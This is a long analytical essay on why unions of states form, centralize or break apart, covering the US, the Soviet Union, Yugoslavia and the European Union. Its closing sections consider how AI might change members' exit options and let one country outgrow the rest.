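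Definitions can also exclude inconvenient cases. Parent does not count a union as voluntary if a large state absorbs a small one, so he leaves out the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in 1958. But Schwartz shows that Syria, the weaker state, pushed for the union. Syrian politicians and officers wanted protection from communists at home and from foreign enemies, and some hoped to gain power for themselves. Egypt was safer and less keen, and used this to drive a hard bargain. The two states united even though the threats they faced were clearly unequal. Syria left after a coup in 1961, so Parent could reply that a union without a shared threat does not last, but that is a weaker claim than that it cannot form. He is also inconsistent about unequal members, because he includes Sweden and Norway, although Sweden had more than twice Norway's population and invaded it in 1814.

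Some federations outside the table formed peacefully, including Canada in 1867 and Australia in 1901. But their members were British colonies with a common monarch and the British navy to protect them. They had never been independent rivals with armies to give up, so we can infer little from them about whether the United States and China could unite.

The bias can also be against confederations. Much of their bad reputation comes from Hamilton and Madison, who surveyed the Greek, German, Swiss and Dutch unions in 1787 to argue for replacing the American one, although the Dutch union had by then lasted 208 years.

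### Which explanation survives

Riker's explanation fits the cases best, but only in a modest form. All three unions that became federations faced some military threat or had a member that wanted to expand, and Gran Colombia broke up soon after its main threat had gone. But the condition is easy to meet, especially if internal threats count, because most groups of neighbouring states before 1900 faced a dangerous neighbour or a rebellion. The Dutch experience in 1672 also shows that even a severe threat need not centralize a union.

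Parent's version is more specific and therefore easier to refute. It explains Gran Colombia well, but Germany and the United Arab Republic show that states can unite when one is in much greater danger than the other. Rector's theory explains why New Jersey wanted a binding union, but not why Bavaria put up with a loose one for more than thirty years. Ziblatt is right about Switzerland and most of Germany but wrong about the Netherlands.

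None of the four gives much weight to the rule for changing the union, though it distinguishes the unions that became federations from the others about as well as threats do. In each of the three that became federations, somebody got around a requirement for unanimity. The Americans let nine states go ahead without the rest, the Swiss liberals relied on a majority after winning a war, and Prussia destroyed the old Confederation. The Dutch provinces kept their vetoes, and their union hardly changed. Six cases cannot prove that the rule was decisive, and the requirement for unanimity may only reflect how much independence the members wanted to keep. But a confederation in which every member can block reform may stay weak for generations without collapsing or becoming a state.

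## Why federations break apart

A federation can break down even after it has solved the problem Hamilton described. In Nigeria, soldiers overthrew federal republics in 1966 and 1983. Argentina went 53 years without a democratic federation. Czechoslovakia split although its quarrels were milder than those of some federations that survived. Filippov and colleagues, who list these failures, argue that a constitution's division of powers is worth little unless politicians gain by respecting it. They think stability depends partly on the election laws that shape political parties, because a party that needs votes in both national and regional elections has a reason to keep the two levels of government working together.

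### One member larger than the rest

Filippov and colleagues also ask whether federations suffer from having one oversized member or too few members. Hale's *Divided We Stand* examines both questions for ethnic federations, in which at least one region is officially associated with an ethnic group. Hale calls such a region a core ethnic region if it has more than half of the country's people, or if it exceeds the next largest region by at least 20% of the country's population.

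| Ethnic federations, 1945–2004 | Collapsed | Gave up ethnic federalism, but the state survived | Still in place in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a core region (14) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Without one (13) | 0 | 2 | 11 |

The table counts Nigeria's second and third republics as one case. A federation counts as collapsed if, for at least a year, the centre lost most of its minority regions or a civil war suspended normal government across the country. Large civil wars accounted for three of the seven collapses, in Nigeria, Pakistan and Yugoslavia.

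If core regions made no difference, the chance that all seven collapses would occur in federations with a core region would be about 0.4%. But that calculation treats the cases as independent, and three of them were communist federations that fell within two years of one another. The federations with a core region were also younger, and none had lasted 20 years by 2004. Since then, Serbia and Montenegro have separated, which adds another collapse to this group, but Belgium, where more than half the people live in Flanders, has lasted more than 30 years as a federation. Ethiopia, which has no core region, fought a war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022 that may have killed several hundred thousand people. The war would probably not count as a collapse, because the government kept control of most of the country.

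Hale gives three reasons why a core region is dangerous. Its government can claim to speak for so many people that it rivals the central government. Smaller regions fear it and doubt that the centre can keep promises to them that the core region dislikes. The core region already has borders and a parliament, so its people can easily imagine it as a separate country.

In Nigeria's first republic, the Northern Region had about 55% of the population. Leaders of the Igbo people in the east thought the North had too much influence, and their region declared independence in 1967. The war that followed lasted three years and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Shortly before the war, Nigeria's military government had divided the four regions into twelve states, six of them in the North. Nigeria has had more coups since, but no region has tried to leave on that scale.

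The number of regions seems to matter less than whether the federation has a dominant core region. No ethnic federation with more than fifteen regions had collapsed by 2004, but fewer than a third of ethnic federations had that many. A core region cannot explain every breakdown either, since no single state dominated the American union in 1861.

### How a way out can ruin a good union

Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, argues that the regional differences often blamed for a federation's troubles are also a common reason for founding one, and notes that French- and German-speaking Swiss share a federation peacefully. Even governments that want exactly the same things have a reason to break a federation's rules, because each keeps the whole gain from its own breach and bears only part of the harm. Retaliation can deter this, but governments can usually tell only roughly who has broken the rules.

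In a common market, each state would like to sell freely to the others while protecting its own firms. Courts and political parties can deal with minor breaches, but serious ones are deterred by the threat that other governments will retaliate with breaches of their own, from trade barriers to war. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) examines what happens to this threat when members can leave.

In one version of the model, two states and a central government can each contribute up to 1 a year to the union. Each full contribution is worth 0.7 to every government, or 2.1 in all, so a government that held back its 1 would lose only 0.7. The governments see an unreliable signal of how much the three are holding back together, and they retaliate when it passes a set level. Retaliation hurts all of them. With the rest of Bednar's assumptions, its severity has these effects:

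| Cost of retaliation to each government | Share of its contribution each holds back | Chance of retaliation in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 0.35% |

If the governments halve the penalty from 2 to 1, they hold back twice as much and retaliate four times as often. But no penalty makes them comply perfectly, and a misleading signal will sometimes set off retaliation when nobody has done anything unusual. Every lasting union therefore goes through periods of retaliation. A member is most tempted to leave when one begins, because it is then comparing independence with a union that is worth less than in normal times.

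Suppose a union is worth 10 to each member in normal times, where this and the following values include what members expect to get later. To sustain that value, they need a punishment for breaches so harsh that the union is worth only 4 to each of them when the punishment starts. At that point they could agree on a milder punishment, which would raise the value to at most 6. If the punishment were milder still, they would lose more from extra breaches than they would gain from the lighter punishment.

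| Value of leaving | What the members do | What each gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stay, even under the full punishment | 10 |
| 5 | Soften the punishment until it leaves them with 5 | Less than 10, perhaps 9 |
| 8 | Leave, or never join | 8 |
| 12 | Leave | 12 |

In the third row, the members lose a union that all of them prefer to independence. The union is worth 10 to each member and independence 8, but even the mildest workable punishment would reduce the union's value to 6, so the members would leave once it began. Because they all know this, the threat of punishment deters no one, and the union cannot work. Bednar suggests that real governments may not foresee this and may form such a union anyway, which would then break up at the first sign of trouble. In the fourth row, every member gains by leaving.

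Bednar concludes that when a working union is better than independence, its members should make leaving as unattractive as they can. For example, if they could reduce the value of leaving from 8 to 3, each would get 10 instead of 8. De Figueiredo and Weingast's model supports the opposite advice, because members who could not leave easily had less power over a greedy central government. Bednar's model has no greedy central government, and its members are all alike. The better advice therefore depends on whether members have more to fear from each other breaking the union's rules or from the central government.

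### The United States in 1861

Before the 1850s, slaveholders had a reason to stay in the American union even when they lost elections. Weingast argues in *American Civil War Project* that the Constitution's protections for slavery were not enough, and that the South also relied on the balance of free and slave states in the Senate. That balance let the South block any law against slavery, so most northern politicians saw little point in proposing one.

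Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2009), in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, count five crises between North and South in the nineteenth century. Congress settled four of them by compromise, in 1820, 1833, 1850 and 1877. They argue that a compromise can hold only if everyone able to disrupt the union expects to do better under the new terms than by disrupting it. In the remaining crisis, in 1861, nobody found such terms.

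Weingast gives two reasons why the balance between free and slave states was hard to restore. The cotton boom had made slaves so expensive that using them in the West no longer paid, which left few places for new slave states. Mass immigration had also made the North grow faster than the South. In November 1860, Abraham Lincoln won the presidency. He opposed any expansion of slavery but promised to leave it alone where it existed. Slaveholders faced the commitment problem that Fearon describes. Even if they believed Lincoln, he could not bind the next president, and their position in the union would keep getting weaker.

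Seven Southern states left the Union before Lincoln took office in March 1861. Many of their leaders overestimated the benefits of independence because they expected Britain, which bought most of its cotton from them, to take their side. The federal army's small size had protected the states from central power, but it also made secession look low-risk, and few people foresaw that the North would enlist some two million men.

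Four more states, Virginia, Arkansas, North Carolina and Tennessee, left that spring. They had been willing to stay in the union, but not to help punish its other members, which closely fits Bednar's model. Virginia's convention rejected secession by about two to one on 4 April. Southern forces then fired on Fort Sumter, a federal post in South Carolina, and Lincoln asked the remaining states for 75,000 militiamen to put down the rebellion. The convention voted to leave on 17 April.

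The two sides also disagreed about whether leaving was lawful, and the Constitution had no provision on secession. Deudney notes in *The Philadelphian system* that both sides had attacked the older idea of a single American people dividing its powers between two levels of government. John C. Calhoun of South Carolina held that the people of each state were sovereign, which implied that a state could withdraw. Daniel Webster of Massachusetts held that sovereignty lay with a national majority.

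Weingast's account explains why compromise became harder, but it probably gives too much weight to the balance between free and slave states in the Senate. That balance ended in 1850, when California joined as a free state, yet the South stayed for another ten years. How much a state depended on slavery seems to have mattered more. Slaves made up nearly half the population of the first seven states to leave, but only about a seventh in the four slave states that never left. A better guarantee for slaveholders might have prevented the war, in which at least 620,000 soldiers died, but only by prolonging slavery.

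### How the largest member ended the Soviet Union

The Soviet constitution gave its fifteen republics a right to secede, but for decades none could use it. Hughes (2017), in *Federalism in Eastern Europe*, points out that scholars have paid more attention to the collapse of the communist federations than to their long survival. The Communist Party explains much of that survival, because officials in every republic owed their careers to it. In March 1990 the republics held competitive elections, and their leaders began to answer to their own voters.

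In *The Makeup and Breakup of Ethnofederal States*, Hale (2005) argues that the Russian Republic, which had just over half of the Soviet population, destroyed the union. Russia's grievances included having to sell oil and gas to the other republics far below market prices and lacking its own party branch and academy of sciences, which the other republics had. In June 1990 its new parliament, led by Boris Yeltsin, declared that Russian laws took precedence over Soviet ones. Russia then broke up the Soviet banking system and claimed the resources on its territory. This left the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, with less money to offer discontented republics and made his promises harder to believe.

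In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union. Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president two months earlier, called on soldiers to obey him, and key units refused to attack his headquarters. The coup failed, but afterwards nobody could count on commanding the whole Soviet army. Ukraine's leaders did not trust Yeltsin any more than they trusted Gorbachev, especially after Yeltsin's spokesman threatened to claim Ukrainian territory if Ukraine left. Ukrainians voted for independence on 1 December. A week later, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the union at an end, although several Central Asian leaders still wanted to keep it.

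Bednar's assumption that every member has the same exit option does not fit the Soviet Union. Russia could leave with most of the oil and gas and stop subsidizing the other republics, whereas the Central Asian republics would lose those subsidies. Russia had the best exit option, and its departure ended the union for all the republics.

The new Russian Federation faced many of the same pressures but survived, and only Chechnya fought for independence. The federation had 32 ethnic regions. Its ethnic Russian majority lived mostly in 57 other regions, and none of these could replace the central government. In 1993 one of them, Sverdlovsk, declared itself the Urals Republic, and Yeltsin dissolved it. In the financial crisis of 1998, more than 60 of the 89 regions adopted their own emergency economic measures. The central government dealt with regions separately and had signed 42 special treaties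 with them by 2001.

Other scholars attribute the difference to what the minorities wanted. Ethnic Russians made up about 85% of Russia's population but only about half of the Soviet Union's, and many people in the Baltic republics remembered being independent. Hale replies that this cannot explain why Russia took the decisive step. His reply is convincing for the last months of 1991, but Lithuania had declared independence in March 1990, before Russia claimed that its laws took precedence over Soviet ones, so the minorities had already weakened the centre. Russia survived but became less federal. From 2005 Vladimir Putin chose the regional governors, who had previously been elected. Elections returned in 2012, but the regions never recovered their former autonomy.

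### Why some break-ups end in war

Yugoslavia's break-up included one short war and two long ones. Serbia had 42% of the population and Croatia, the next largest republic, had 20%. In May 1991 Serbia's leaders refused to let the Croatian representative take his turn as head of the collective presidency. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June. The federal army fought in Slovenia for ten days and then withdrew, after fewer than a hundred deaths. The war in Croatia continued on and off until 1995, and the one in Bosnia killed about 100,000 people.

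Few Serbs lived in Slovenia, but they made up about 12% of the population in Croatia and 31% in Bosnia. Serbia's leaders could therefore let Slovenia secede without giving up people or land they claimed. They were unwilling to give these up in Croatia and Bosnia, and most of the federal army was on their side.

Czechoslovakia's federal economic reforms cut subsidies to Slovakia, and Slovakia's government rejected them. Václav Klaus, who had designed the reforms and won the Czech election of 1992, refused to compromise. Czech leaders had little reason to fight to keep a partner that cost them money. The two governments agreed to separate at the end of 1992, although majorities of both Czechs and Slovaks wanted to keep the federation. The border between the republics was already settled, and neither claimed the other's land. They divided most federal property two to one, roughly in line with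 population.

Singapore left Malaysia in August 1965, after less than two years as a member, because Malaysia's leaders wanted it out. Singapore's population was mostly Chinese, and its governing party was challenging the Malay politicians who led the federation. Riots between Malays and Chinese had killed dozens of people the year before. The separation agreement protected the water supply that Singapore received from Malaysia, and the rest of the federation held together. Bednar's model doesn't cover break-ups like this, in which the other members think they will be better off without one member.

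The South's secession from the United States in 1861 was more like Croatia's secession than Slovenia's. The North stood to lose the mouth of the Mississippi and several forts. Lincoln also thought that if a minority could leave whenever it lost an election, the new southern union would soon break up too. These few cases suggest that separation is more likely to be peaceful when neither side claims people or land across the new border and the side that stays loses little.

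The Soviet Union looks like an exception. About 25 million ethnic Russians lived in the other republics, but Yeltsin accepted the existing borders, partly because breaking up the union removed Gorbachev from power. Wars broke out inside several of the smaller republics, but Russia and Ukraine separated peacefully. Russia later recovered its strength and, under another leader, stopped accepting the 1991 borders. It seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

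### Should members have a legal way out?

Filippov and colleagues want constitutions to forbid secession, and Bednar thinks such a ban may help and can do little harm. Bednar cites Chen and Ordeshook (1994), who argue that a ban can be useful even though no clause enforces itself. With a ban in place, each member expects the others to punish a secession and is therefore more willing to join in. But punishing a secession also burdens the members that do it, and a member may leave to avoid taking part, as Virginia did.

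A legal right to secede has often mattered less than power. The Soviet republics had this right but could not use it while the Communist Party was strong, and Ethiopia's constitutional right to secede did not prevent the war in Tigray.

The case for a legal way to leave rests partly on justice. An article in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, credits eighteenth-century Americans with the idea that a people may, under certain conditions, have a moral right to secede. The conditions matter because in 1861 southern leaders appealed to self-government to protect slavery, and the slaves had no vote on secession. A region that leaves may also have minorities who want to stay, as Croatia did. Even so, people whose government persecutes them have a strong claim to leave, and a ban on secession would help that government keep them.

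An agreed procedure can also make violence less likely. After Quebec's voters narrowly rejected sovereignty in 1995, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that a province could not leave on its own, but that a clear vote to leave would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate. The charter of Serbia and Montenegro let either republic hold a referendum on independence after three years. In 2006, 55.5% of Montenegro's voters chose to leave, just above the 55% that the European Union had asked for, and Serbia accepted the result. The Soviet government introduced a procedure in April 1990 that required a two-thirds vote and a wait of up to five years, but Lithuania had already declared independence, and no republic left that way.

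A compulsory wait before leaving could give a union some of the benefits of banning exit while still letting members leave. In the earlier example, a member with an exit worth 8 leaves to escape a punishment that is about to begin. If the wait were longer than the punishment, the member would have to endure the punishment anyway. By the time it could leave, the union would be worth 10 to it again, so it would stay. A member with an exit worth 12 would still leave, as it should. But a member that had given notice would have little reason to obey the rules while it waited, so the union might have to hold a deposit that the member would lose if it broke them.

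### When AI makes leaving more attractive

Under Bednar's model, a union could fail if AI made it easier for members to manage alone, though Bednar does not discuss AI. Suppose AI let each member defend itself and produce most of what it used to buy from the others, raising the value of leaving from 3 to 8 while the union was still worth 10. The union would fail even though no member had become more hostile or less honest, and every member would end up with 8 instead of 10.

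If AI instead doubled every value in the example, the union would be worth 20 in normal times and 8 at the start of a full punishment, and leaving would be worth 6, so the members would still stay. The danger therefore depends on whether AI raises the value of independence more than the value of the union. Members that shared chips, electricity and research might gain a good deal from staying together.

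AI might also make leaving more attractive to only one member, perhaps the one with most of the data centres. Suppose a union of three members is worth 10 to each, and leaving becomes worth 12 to one of them but stays at 3 for the others. Together they have 30 inside the union and would have 18 outside it. The other two could each give the strong member 1.5, which would leave it with 13 and each of them with 8.5. This would meet Mittal and colleagues' condition that everyone able to disrupt the union must gain from the new bargain.

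Even this bargain might not last, because any punishment that took more than 1 from the strong member would make it leave. To keep it in, the others would have to excuse it from nearly all punishment, and it could then break the rules with little consequence. If its AI kept improving, it could also ask for more the next year.

A member that led in AI would be gaining strength and could wait to leave, so the other members would have more reason to act early. They might use force while they still could, for instance by seizing its data centres. In 1861, by contrast, the slave states were losing influence and left the United States before they became weaker.

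Past federations usually had years to adjust when the value of leaving changed. The US Senate was balanced between free and slave states for half a century, and Congress spent most of 1850 negotiating that year's compromise. If the value of leaving could double in a few months, a union might need to review its terms on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a crisis.

A federation could also try to stop some members from gaining better exit options than others, by spreading chip factories, power stations and data centres so that no member could manage alone. Nigeria did something similar when it divided the North. But a member that cannot manage alone also has less protection against an abusive central government.

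AI models would be harder for a union to share than a dam or naval base, because a member that left could keep a copy of any model file it held. Giving every member a copy of the union's best model would make membership more valuable, but it would also make leaving more attractive. The union could avoid handing out copies by running the model only on central computers, but whoever controlled those computers could then cut off any member.

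## Whether the European Union is settling between alliance and state

The European Union has lasted more than seventy years, counting from its first institutions in 1952, without becoming a state or breaking up. It has 27 members and about 450 million people, and only one member has left. Supporters of almost every view about unions cite it as evidence, because it works like a federation in some fields and like an alliance in others.

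### How the Union gained its powers

In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority, so that neither could arm against the other. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them. From the start, the High Authority of the new Coal and Steel Community could fine companies and charge them a levy of up to 1% on what they produced, without asking any government for the money. For coal and steel, the six countries had thus adopted Hamilton's remedy for weak confederations, a central authority that acts directly on those it governs instead of through the member governments.

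They founded a wider Economic Community a few years later, but its treaty did not settle whether European law overrode national law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg ruled in 1964 that it did, in a case that began when a Milan lawyer refused to pay a small electricity bill. The Court has no police and relies on national judges to apply its rulings. A company that thinks a national rule breaks European law can sue in an ordinary national court, and the judge may ask the Court of Justice what the European rule means. If the two rules conflict, the judge must set the national one aside, so a government that wants to disobey European law has to defy its own courts.

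Some governments have disobeyed the European Union's Court of Justice. In 2021 Poland kept a disciplinary body for judges that the Court had told it to suspend, and the Court fined it €1 million a day. Poland did not pay, so the European Commission, the Union's executive, deducted the money from funds it owed Poland. This method works only against members that receive a lot of money from the Union.

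Governments resisted majority voting for longer. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle kept French ministers away from meetings for seven months to prevent it, and for two decades afterwards governments seldom outvoted one another on anything important. From 1987 they used majority voting to create a single market. Most laws now need the support of 15 of the 27 members, representing 65% of the population. In some economic matters the Union has more power over its members than the US federal government has over the states, which use tax breaks to compete for companies. In 2024 the Court upheld an order that Ireland collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, despite years of opposition from the Irish government.

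Twenty-one members also share a currency, the euro, and a central bank that sets one interest rate. McNamara (2004), in *Making Money*, compared the euro with the greenback, the paper money of the American Civil War, and asked whether a common currency leads to further political union. So far the euro has led to a rescue fund and common supervision of large banks, but not to a common treasury. The Union's yearly budget is about 1% of its members' income, while the American federal government spends more than 20% of national income.

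| Power | Position in 2026 | Closest form |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National courts apply European law over national law | Federation |
| Single market | Majorities bind every member | Federation |
| Currency | One central bank for 21 members | Federation, for those 21 |
| Borrowing | The Commission borrows for purposes the members approve | In between |
| Taxes | Mostly national contributions; any member can veto a new source | Confederation |
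| Foreign policy | Usually unanimous | Confederation |
| Armed forces | Each member commands its own | Alliance |
| Leaving | Legal after two years' notice | Looser than most confederations |

### The European army of 1952

The members once came close to giving up control of their armies. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States wanted West Germany to rearm. Many French people feared a German army so soon after the war, so Prime Minister René Pleven proposed that German soldiers serve in a European one. The six members of the European Coal and Steel Community signed a treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952, with a common budget and a common uniform.

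West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the European Defence Community treaty. French governments put off the vote for two years because they could not count on a majority, and on 30 August 1954 the National Assembly ended the plan by 319 votes to 264. According to an essay from Bocconi University, a war in Europe seemed less likely by then because Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended. Some deputies feared for French sovereignty, and others disliked Britain's absence. France then accepted German rearmament inside NATO, which West Germany joined in 1955.

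The fading Soviet threat, to which Riker and Parent could both point, cannot alone explain why France rejected the European Defence Community treaty, because the Dutch and the Belgians ratified it in 1954, after Stalin's death. The French were at least as worried about Germany as about the Soviet Union. American troops were also already in Europe, and NATO offered protection for a much smaller loss of sovereignty. Threats probably push states to unite mainly when no outside protector offers them an easier way to stay safe.

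### Economic interest, a leading state, or security

Andrew Moravcsik argues in *The Choice for Europe* (1998) that governments integrated mainly for economic reasons. French farmers and German manufacturers wanted markets abroad, so their governments bargained over terms, and the governments that needed a deal least got the most. They gave powers to common institutions so that nobody could easily back out. This explains why the Union is strong in trade and weak in defence, where producers had less to gain from integration. It explains the Union's origins less well, since, as Pedersen observes in *Cooperative hegemony* (2002), Moravcsik starts with the treaty of 1957 and leaves out the earlier coal and steel community, where the security motive was plainest.

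Pedersen argues that a large state that is militarily weak or in decline can gain influence by sharing power with its neighbours. It gives them a permanent say and some money, so they have less reason to combine against it or to leave. In return, it gets a larger market and can spread its own ideas, as Germany did when the members modelled the European Central Bank on the Bundesbank. Pedersen thinks Germany at first sought stability and acceptance, and from the late 1970s increasingly shaped the Union to its own advantage. He adds that the single market made leaving harder for sceptical members.

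The theory requires neighbours to be fairly afraid of the leading state, and Pedersen says it would be seriously weakened if states built common institutions while that fear was declining. The euro fits the theory, since governments agreed on it in December 1991, a year after German reunification had alarmed Paris and London. The Union's large pandemic fund of 2020 is harder to explain, because by then many members were complaining that Germany spent too little. Pedersen can respond with his claim that the theory mainly explains how unions begin. He also allows that such a union may develop into a federation, but expects this to be slow because national loyalties would first have to weaken a great deal.

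A third group of scholars compares the Union with past states. McNamara and Kelemen (2021), in *State-building and the European Union*, argue that rulers centralized power most completely when both markets and military danger pushed them to. Europe had the market pressure without the danger, so it got strong courts but little money or force to back them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2022) objects that they ignore when the Union was founded. Medieval kings built the first royal armies and tax offices in places that had little of either, whereas France and the Netherlands already had both in 1952. A new danger might therefore strengthen the member states instead of the centre.

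### Did the invasion of Ukraine centralize the Union?

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the Union the external threat it had lacked. Philipp Genschel found in *Bellicist integration?* (2022) that almost no military or fiscal power had moved to the centre, and that European institutions had mostly helped national governments to strengthen their own. In *War and integration* (2023), Genschel, Leek and Weyns explain that a threat leads to federation only if central control is more efficient and voters accept it. They judge that the first months of the war moved the Union towards a decentralized alliance instead. By contrast, the Union's formal powers grew after the euro crisis and the pandemic, according to SciPod, a research news service.

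Those studies cover only the start of the war, and joint borrowing has grown since.

| Programme | Agreed | Largest amount | Who repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic recovery | 2020 | €750 billion in 2018 prices, more than half of it grants | The Union for the grants, by 2058; members for their loans |
| Defence loans (SAFE) | May 2025 | €150 billion | The members that borrow |
| Loan to Ukraine | December 2025 | €90 billion | Ukraine, if Russia pays reparations |

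Under the defence scheme, Security Action for Europe, the Commission borrows cheaply and lends the money to governments, which own the weapons and command the soldiers. The scheme still gives the Union some influence over what governments buy, because at least 65% of the value must normally come from Europe or Ukraine. The Commission has also let members exceed the Union's deficit limits to pay for defence, which helps them arm themselves without giving the Union any forces of its own.

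The sums are still small compared with national defence budgets. According to EconoTimes' *EU Borrowing Channels €14.8 Billion to Ukraine and Defense Programs* (2026), the Commission paid out €14.8 billion for national defence plans and Ukraine in the first half of 2026, while member states expected to spend €454 billion on defence in the full year. The payments, including those to Ukraine, equalled about 6.5% of half a year's expected spending.

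Some governments asked for less in SAFE loans than the Commission had expected, which left €21.3 billion for a second round (The Brussels Times, *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*, 2026). By 2 December nine countries had asked for €12.1 billion of that, about three quarters of it for their own forces (The Brussels Times, *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan*, 2026). A country like Germany, which can borrow cheaply on its own, has little use for such loans.

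These figures fit Genschel's view better than the expectation of a European army. The repeated borrowing is better evidence for centralization. In 2020 governments presented the pandemic fund as a single exception, but five years later they borrowed together twice more. By June 2026 they were already arguing over a successor to the defence loans, according to Euronews' *The path to SAFE II* (2026).

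### What leaving cost Britain

British voters chose to leave the European Union by 52% to 48% in June 2016, and Britain left in January 2020 under a treaty clause that lets any member withdraw after two years' notice. Nobody threatened force. Britain agreed to pay roughly £30 billion for commitments it had made as a member, but the larger cost has been slower growth. Britain's official forecaster assumes leaving will make the country about 4% less productive in the long run. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it had already reduced national income by 6 to 8%, though their figure depends on how Britain would have grown as a member, which nobody can observe.

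Britain also could not leave completely. To avoid checkpoints on the Irish border, it agreed that Northern Ireland would keep following many European rules on goods, which led to checks on goods moving between parts of the United Kingdom. Talks on letting British firms take a larger part in the new defence loan scheme failed in November 2025 because the two sides could not agree on a fee.

No other member has followed Britain out. Marine Le Pen in France and Matteo Salvini in Italy both dropped the idea of giving up the euro. The other 27 governments stayed united and negotiated through one representative, so Britain could not bargain with them separately. Britain had long resisted a common military headquarters, and it might have blocked or weakened the pandemic fund that the remaining members agreed on six months after it left. Its exit may therefore have left the Union more centralized.

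Bednar's model implies that a union can enforce its rules more easily when leaving would hurt its members, and Brexit is consistent with this. But Britain had its own currency, and a euro country would find leaving much harder. In July 2015 Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms for a rescue loan, and eight days later their government accepted terms at least as harsh. Greek banks were already shut, and leaving the euro would have meant introducing a new currency in the middle of a panic. Greece illustrates the danger in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model that members with the worst exit options get the worst bargains.

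Britain may rejoin the European Union. In October 2026 officials in Brussels wanted to know how serious Prime Minister Andy Burnham was about doing so, according to a headline beside The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026).

### Vetoes and new members in late 2026

Montenegro could become the 28th member in 2028, while Ukraine still has no date, as Tageblatt reported in *Montenegros EU-Beitritt rückt in greifbare Nähe* (2026). Every new member makes unanimity harder. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of blocking any given decision, whatever the others do. Six members would then agree on 89% of decisions, 27 members on 58%, and 35 members on 49%.

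In September, eleven EU states, including France and Germany, called for more majority voting in foreign policy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. On 6 October the Commission proposed majority voting for sanctions and some tax matters. Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (2026) reports that the plan would keep unanimity for the final decision to admit a country and let members appeal when vital interests are at stake. The plan also suggests a 15-year safeguard for future members. Other members could suspend a new member's vote in the most serious cases, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026).

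The proposal relies on *passerelle* ("footbridge") clauses, which let members adopt majority voting without a new treaty. But members must agree unanimously to use them, and the general clause excludes military and defence decisions. In *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union*, Duff (2026) doubts that such measures will keep the institutions working as more countries join.

Some vetoes have less legal protection. Each country's membership talks now require about 150 unanimous decisions, and the Commission has considered cutting this to about 70, according to Federalna's *Evropska komisija će predložiti temeljitu reformu odlučivanja uoči budućeg proširenja EU* (2026). Nikolaos Tzifakis notes in BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* that unanimity at the intermediate steps is required only by the frameworks that members adopt for each negotiation, not by the treaties.

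EU governments have also used an emergency clause to get around a veto. Until December 2025 they had to agree unanimously every six months to keep Russian state assets frozen. They then invoked a clause meant for economic emergencies to freeze about €210 billion indefinitely by majority vote, over Hungarian and Slovak objections. The Americans, the Swiss and the Prussians each escaped a unanimity rule before they formed a federation, but the EU changed the rule only for this decision and did not amend the treaty.

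### What would count as a lasting form

| View | What it should have predicted | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unions are stages | Powers move to the centre and stay there | True of law and money, not of taxes or armies |
| Independent powers balance each other | Members drift apart after the Soviet collapse | They adopted a common currency |
| Members and centre can check each other | Shared powers last without tyranny or break-up | True so far, but the centre has no army to check |
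| Security communities need no merger | Peace lasts while armies stay separate | True, though members merged much of their economic law |
| Peace depends on a protector | Unity weakens as American support becomes doubtful | Members have armed and borrowed together |

The view that independent powers balance each other explains the European Union least well. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, warned in 1990 that Europe would become more prone to war once the superpowers withdrew, yet no two members of the Union have fought. A realist can answer that the Americans never fully withdrew, but this also means that Europe has not yet had to rely on a security community or mutual checks alone to keep the peace.

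If the United States removed most of its forces while Russia remained hostile, Europeans would lose the alternative to a common army that France had in 1954. Their response would be strong evidence that the EU's present form can last if they relied on national armies and joint planning, and strong evidence against it if they created a standing army that the EU paid for and could send into battle by majority vote.

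Decisions about money will give an earlier indication. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a larger budget for 2028 to 2034, including a yearly levy on big companies, which every member must approve. The Union must also start repaying its pandemic debt in 2028. If governments repay it from national contributions and let the defence loans expire, the centre will have gained little power. If they keep replacing old common debt with new, and agree on a common tax to pay the interest, the Union will have gained two of the powers that the American states gave their federal government in 1789.

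The Union's present form could also fail by loosening, if members left or ignored its law. The departure of a euro country would be more damaging than Brexit, because savers in other weak members might move their money abroad in case their own country left next. If a large member ignored the Court for years, and received so little money from the Union that deducting fines from it would not hurt, the others would see that they could disobey too.

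## Whether AI would let one power outgrow every coalition

Members of a union can restrain its strongest member, or its centre, only while those who want to do so are together strong enough. Germany, for example, produces about a quarter of the European Union's output, so the other members together outweigh it. If AI let one power outweigh all the others combined, no coalition could balance it, and fellow members of a union could not hold it to the rules. People who disagree about whether alliances and federations have a future in a world of advanced AI therefore disagree largely about how far ahead one power could get.

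### How a lead in time becomes a lead in size

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes two ways a leading country might outgrow all the others combined without attacking anyone. Its growth might keep accelerating, or it might claim resources that nobody owns yet.

Economies today grow roughly exponentially. If one country's economy is eight times as large as another's and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work people can, might change this once it also controls capable robots. A country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

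Suppose a follower reaches every level of output exactly one year after the leader. In the steady case, output grows by 10% a year. In the accelerating case, the leader's output first takes five years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

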